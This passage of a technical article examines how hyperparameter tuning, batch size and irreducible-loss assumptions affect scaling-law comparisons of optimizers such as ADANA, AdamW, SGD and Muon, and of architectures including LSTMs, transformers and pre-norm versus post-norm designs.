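and weight decay that falls roughly as 1/t. It also multiplies the averaged gradient by (1 + t)^(1−κ), where κ controls how much weight old gradients get. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, who developed it, trained models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They searched for the best learning rates of each optimizer on models of up to 664 million parameters and fitted a formula to set the rates for larger ones.

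AdamW needed up to 40 percent more compute than ADANA to reach the same loss, and ADANA's advantage grew with scale. The fitted exponents for the different optimizers were nearly equal, between 0.211 and 0.218, but even a difference this small can produce a visible trend. If one optimizer had the lowest of these exponents and another the highest, their relative efficiency would change by about 20 percent over a 250-fold increase in compute, roughly the range between the team's 186M and 2.6B models. The difference in exponents is still far smaller than the gap between 0.12 and 0.31.

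The trend also depended on κ. ADANA's advantage grew with model size when κ was 0.85, but shrank when κ was 0.75, ending below 20 percent. Batch size, which was 65,536 tokens in most runs, mattered too. With batches eight times larger, ADANA did badly at the smallest model size, where a run lasted only 1,743 updates, but improved steadily as models grew. Anyone who tested only the larger batch could mistake this recovery for a higher exponent. Part of the 40 percent also comes from ADANA's falling weight decay, and giving AdamW a similar one saved it about 10 percent.

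Comparisons of AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale the updates of individual parameters, give conflicting results. In *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, Kim, Song and Yun (2026) fitted an exponent of 0.021 for AdamW and 0.005 for SGD, but they used five small model sizes and a constant learning rate, and they don't report tuning at each size. Both exponents are also far below the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues found for loss against compute. So the comparison can't show that the exponents would differ between well-tuned runs.

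In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found nearly equal slopes for AdamW and SGD on small transformers. They gave SGD high momentum, meaning a long running average of past gradients, and no weight decay, as an earlier study had recommended. SGD was still unstable, and they found it nearly impossible to scale with batches of more than 128 sequences. This fits with *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026), where SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, for both image and language models. If a ladder uses a large batch at every model size, SGD's results may therefore reflect its trouble with large batches.

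SGD's learning rate is also easy to set far from its best value. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), SGD needed a learning rate at least 100 times higher than Adam did. In the main comparison, SGD reached its best loss at the highest rate tried, and the wider of two models did worse than the narrower one with SGD but better with AdamW. A scaling curve drawn from those SGD runs would make larger models look worse.

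In a theoretical analysis by Kim, Song and Yun, whether SGD and signSGD have the same compute exponent depends on the data. SignSGD uses only the sign of each gradient and is a simple substitute for Adam. Their mathematical model describes the data with two numbers, one for how quickly the variation in the inputs falls off from one direction to the next and one for the target. With the best learning rate at each size, the two optimizers have the same exponent for some values of these numbers, but signSGD has the higher exponent for others, where noise from random sampling limits SGD. For example, with 0.7 for the inputs and 1.1 for the target, their formulas give about 0.72 for signSGD and 0.64 for SGD.

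signSGD achieves this only if the learning rate γ shrinks as model size M grows. Over much of the range they studied, signSGD's loss includes a noise term proportional to γ²·M. If every model uses the same γ, chosen to suit one size, the theory predicts that this term grows with M and the best exponent falls to zero, so the loss can stop following a scaling law.

*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for the last layer of a language model studied on its own. The paper compares seven optimizers, including SGD, Adam and Muon. Within a single run, the loss fell at a rate that depended on the optimizer. But when the learning rate and batch size were tuned for each amount of data D, the best loss fell as D^(−1/3) for all seven. The best learning rate stayed the same for SGD but fell as D grew for Adam,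 so a fixed rate would have put Adam but not SGD at a disadvantage on longer runs.

### LSTMs and transformers

Architectures are harder to compare fairly than optimizers, because researchers have spent years learning how to train the popular ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The fitted exponents relating loss to compute were 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Transformers were 7.9 times more efficient at a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29 times more efficient at 2.5 nats.

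The team used the exponent gap to explain a decade of progress in training methods, so its size has large consequences. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3×10^22 operations, they estimated that methods had become 3,360 times more efficient. Under Kaplan's rule for model size, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. When they made the exponent gap 25 percent narrower or wider and kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total efficiency gain ranged from a factor of 485 to 35,860.

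A very small tuning error could narrow or widen the gap between the exponents by a quarter, or 0.0065. The fit starts at 10^16 operations, and the largest LSTM, with 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, took about 10^17 operations to train. Over that tenfold range, an exponent error of 0.0065 corresponds to a change of only 1.5 percent in the reducible loss at one end relative to the other.

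The team tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight values at each of eleven widths. But the tuning runs used only about one token per parameter, while the full runs used 40. Rules that lower the learning rate with the square root or cube root of training length suggest that the chosen rates were three to six times too high for the full runs, unless the LSTMs and transformers behaved unusually. If this hurt both architectures equally at every size, the exponent gap would remain, but nobody has tested that. The team kept the batch size and most other settings fixed.

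Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call "the burden of optimality". They report 95 percent intervals no wider than ±0.001 for their fitted exponents, but expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the data. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and say that extensive sweeps at every size might improve the LSTM exponent. Their comparison of a modern transformer with one that lacked the improvements made since 2017 is easier to trust, because the two designs are similar. The exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, which they treat as practically equal.

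### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues used a much larger hyperparameter search to compare two transformer designs. The designs differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep the values inside a network in a steady range. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the running total after each block adds its output. Pre-norm normalizes the input to each block instead. Researchers proposed pre-norm for large language models in 2018, but an influential 2019 study found post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. The question was largely settled only in 2020, when a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training.

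Lourie and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could have found the answer sooner using small models. They tried 128 pre-norm configurations at each of 4M, 34M and 134M parameters. For post-norm, they tried 511 configurations at 4M, 512 at 34M and 128 at 134M. The experiment took about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion parameters.

Post-norm was harder to tune than pre-norm at every size. As pre-norm models grew, more of the random configurations ended close to the best loss. With post-norm, this share rose only slightly, and many runs still clustered around a distinctly worse loss. Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested, though a smaller search may have hurt post-norm at the largest size, where it got a quarter as many tries as at the smaller ones. On several benchmarks where small models show some ability, models with equal loss scored about the same regardless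 of design, so pre-norm's lower loss should reflect a real advantage.

Beyond the tested range, post-norm eventually wins if each design has its own irreducible loss E, but pre-norm stays ahead if both share one.

The experiment has little power to choose between these fits. At each model size, runs with different amounts of data help estimate E + A/N^α, the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Three sizes give three such sums, which are just enough to solve for E, A and α but leave none to check the fit. There is still a reasonable argument for using the same E for both designs. If each could predict the text as well as possible given unlimited parameters and data, E would depend only on the text.

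Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better both near the data and under the shared fit. They write that a design that is better in theory is still worse in practice if nobody can find good settings for it.

Wen and colleagues' longest forecast for Muon has a similar weakness. They fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The two laws have different irreducible losses (E). Muon's lead at 1.2 billion parameters was only about 0.01 nats, so a small error in either optimizer's E could create or remove the predicted crossover.
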